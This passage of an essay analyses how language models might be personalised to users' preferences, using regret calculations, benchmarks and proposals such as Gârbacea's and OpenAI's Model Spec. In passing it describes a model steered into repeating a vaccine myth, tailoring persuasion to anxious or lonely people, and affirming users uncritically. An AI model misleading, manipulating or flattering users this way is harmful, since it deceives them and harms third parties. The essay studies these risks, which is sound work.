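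*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an almost identical headline figure, but it means something else. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.94% accuracy without any information about the user, partly because some things one person asks for would please nearly anyone. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general, with human ratings for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale. Adding users' raw histories lowered the models' accuracy. It recovered, and often rose above its original level, when another model first turned the history into a list of what the user probably wanted.

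Communities are hard for models to imitate too. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on the norms of contrasting Reddit communities. The best model scored about 65%, while human experts scored 81%. Since even the experts disagreed with about a fifth of the answer key, perfect steering may not be a meaningful target for a community.

### Who gets the default?

Some users never say what they want, and others would rather not tell a company about their religion or health. They all get the default behavior, so a steerable model still needs a compromise for that default.

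Suppose 30% of each group steers the model perfectly and the rest use the default. The best default is still the mixture of 20% x and 80% y, and each group's average regret falls from 2.4 to 1.68. A default chosen by averaging would give x to everyone who doesn't steer, leaving B with an average regret of 2.8.

The two groups may not be equally likely to steer. If half of A's members steer but only a tenth of B's do, the default that minimises worst-group regret gives y 92% of the time and z 8%, and both groups have an average regret of 1.66. The default has moved towards B, which relies on it more. That seems right if B's members steer less because they find the settings confusing, and less obviously right if they don't care enough to change them.

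However, averaging steerers and non-steerers together hides the effect on members of A who don't steer. They lose 3.3 points on average under this new default, more than under the old one. A developer who treats the non-steerers in each group as a separate group would go back to the 20–80 mixture, where they lose 2.4 points whichever group they belong to. Counting them separately is fairer to people who can't use the settings, since they don't benefit from other people's ability to steer.

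### The case for personal preferences

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a model trained on pooled preferences serves an average user who doesn't exist. If 60% of annotators want direct replies and 40% want caveats, pooling makes the model direct with everyone. Someone may also be in the minority on formality, detail and tone at once. If people split 60–40 on each of the three independently, a model that always sides with the majority fully suits only 22% of them.

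The paper adds that a few thousand annotators can't represent billions of users, and that what one person wants varies with expertise and urgency. It cites Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to support the view that no way of combining preferences is neutral, but concedes that the theorem's formal conditions don't apply directly to RLHF. Personalisation would let people decide for themselves what a good answer is, and would save them from repeating the same instructions.

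Gârbacea replies to six objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Pooled models already satisfy most people | Satisfied users have nothing to compare them with, and averages hide badly served minorities |
| A model for every user costs too much | Small add-ons to a shared model are cheap, and one system serves thousands of them from a single processor |
| Society needs shared standards | Style can vary while rules on accuracy and safety stay the same |
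| Personal profiles make manipulation easier | Pooled models also influence people, by imposing the majority's norms |
| Preferences are unstable | Some are stable, such as communication style, and a model can treat the rest as temporary |
| Better capabilities should come first | A model that ignores a user's level of expertise is already failing at its task |

The replies on cost and capabilities are convincing. Gârbacea's first reply, that people lack a comparison, is weaker because PRISM-X gave people that comparison. They rated the personalised model only slightly above the pooled one, though the study probably underestimates the gap. Gârbacea's paper cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark that includes tasks such as writing in a user's own style, where a record of their past writing is especially useful.

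The reply about manipulation doesn't answer the objection. A pooled model can push everyone towards the same norms, but it can't choose the argument most likely to persuade a particular anxious or lonely person. Elsewhere, Gârbacea takes this danger seriously and describes how a system might gradually shape the wishes it is supposed to serve.

Gârbacea also calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning it helps minorities without making the majority worse off. That holds only if steering is accurate. In the worked example, group A has zero regret under averaging but 1.75 under full steering at 75% accuracy.

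The paper's limits on personalisation leave much of the aggregation problem unsolved. It would freely personalise style, format and level of detail, require safeguards on value-laden topics, and apply universal rules to factual accuracy and harm to others. The choice between averaging and minimax regret matters most on value-laden topics, where someone still has to decide which safeguards apply to everyone.

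### Answers that affect other people

Regret, as defined so far, measures only what users think of the answers they receive. In the vaccine example, a steerable model always gives the false answer to the 5% who want it and never to anyone else. All users then have zero regret, but the children of the misled 5% may go unvaccinated.

The same is true of the answer that demeans a tenth of the population. A steerable model would give the people it insults respectful answers but still show the insult to everybody around them. If they care what others read, their regret isn't zero.

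Steering can also narrow what people hear. A user who wants constant agreement has no regret when the model provides it, so regret doesn't measure this harm. Gârbacea worries that people who each use a different version of the model may lose the common knowledge that public debate needs. But pooled models can narrow debate in another way. The paper cites a 2026 study in which essays that stayed neutral on a contested question became nearly 70% more common after extensive use of language models.

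Gârbacea proposes satisfying preferences only within limits that guarantee some exposure to other views, which many users may want anyway. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly to avoid echo chambers, but an ensemble of just two policies could still create them, with one policy on each side of a political divide.

Training on a group's opinions can change unrelated behaviour. Zhao and colleagues showed their models posts by people a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. Models trained on Democrats' answers tended to affirm the author more than before, and models trained on Republicans' answers tended to do so less, although the posts didn't reveal the author's politics. Zhao and colleagues caution that this may reflect moral views absorbed in training rather than flattery. Either way, a user who chose a political perspective would also get different personal advice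 without asking for it.

### Lotteries and fixed compromises

A developer who can't identify users could still vary the answers by drawing them at random. A lottery can equalise the groups' average regret, but each user gets only one answer at a time:

| Policy | A's average loss | B's average loss | Largest loss from one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always y | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 20% x, 80% y | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4 |
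| 64% x, 36% z | 2.55 | 2.55 | 7 |
| 70% x, 30% z | 2.1 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Full steering, 75% accurate | 1.75 | 1 | 7 |

The fixed compromise does best in the last column. Sampling from an ensemble of extreme policies is like the third and fourth rows, where a member of A sometimes gets z and loses seven points. Steering has the same problem whenever the model misjudges a user, and its mistakes may be worse than a lottery's because that user could get the wrong answer every time.

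Bad draws mostly even out for someone who asks many similar questions. Over 100 answers from the 20–80 mixture, a member of B would almost always lose an average of between 2.2 and 2.6 points per answer. But someone who asks once whether a chest pain needs an ambulance gets only one draw, with no later answers to offset a bad one. A fixed compromise therefore makes more sense for rare, serious questions, and a lottery for frequent, minor ones. Sampling also stops a model from giving millions of people the same story idea, a benefit that regret doesn't measure.

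Chatbots usually let users ask for another answer, which undermines the lottery because a member of B who gets x can try again until y appears. This is a harmless but clumsy way to steer the model when the preference is about style, but on factual questions it lets people redraw until they get the answer they want.

### Where everyone still needs one rule

Developers already combine these approaches. OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the 2025 versions, some rules apply to everyone, such as the ban on helping to make biological weapons. Many others, including those on tone, are defaults that users or the businesses building on the model can change. On contested questions, the default is to describe the significant views fairly, which is close to Overton pluralism.

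OpenAI also consulted the public in 2025. About 1,000 people from different countries ranked answers to sensitive prompts, and the company compared their judgements with its *Model Spec* and revised some parts of it. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them using Polis. Anthropic then used Polis's group-informed consensus score to choose principles that had support across the opinion groups, and trained a model on them. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues point out that such a constitution is itself the result of combining preferences, and that someone must still decide what to do when its principles conflict.

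Worst-group regret could show how much each group would lose under a rule, which rankings and votes don't show. To set a default, a developer would estimate the regret of the people likely to keep it. To set a limit on steering, the developer would compare how much users lose if the model withholds an answer with how much other people lose if the model gives it.

In the example of the demeaning answer, the 90% who prefer it lose 1 point each if the developer forbids it. Suppose the other 10% lose 2.5 points each if their neighbours can get it, half what they would lose by getting it themselves. If the only options are to allow or forbid the answer, minimax regret forbids it, because 1 is less than 2.5. Averaging allows it, because 0.9 × 1 is more than 0.1 × 2.5.

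The same calculation can give bad results on factual questions. Suppose the 5% who believe the vaccine myth lose 4 points when the model contradicts them, and everyone else loses only 1 point when the model misleads those believers. Minimax regret then lets the believers steer the model into repeating the myth. A developer would therefore have to set rules on accuracy first, on grounds other than regret, and compare regrets only among policies that follow those rules.
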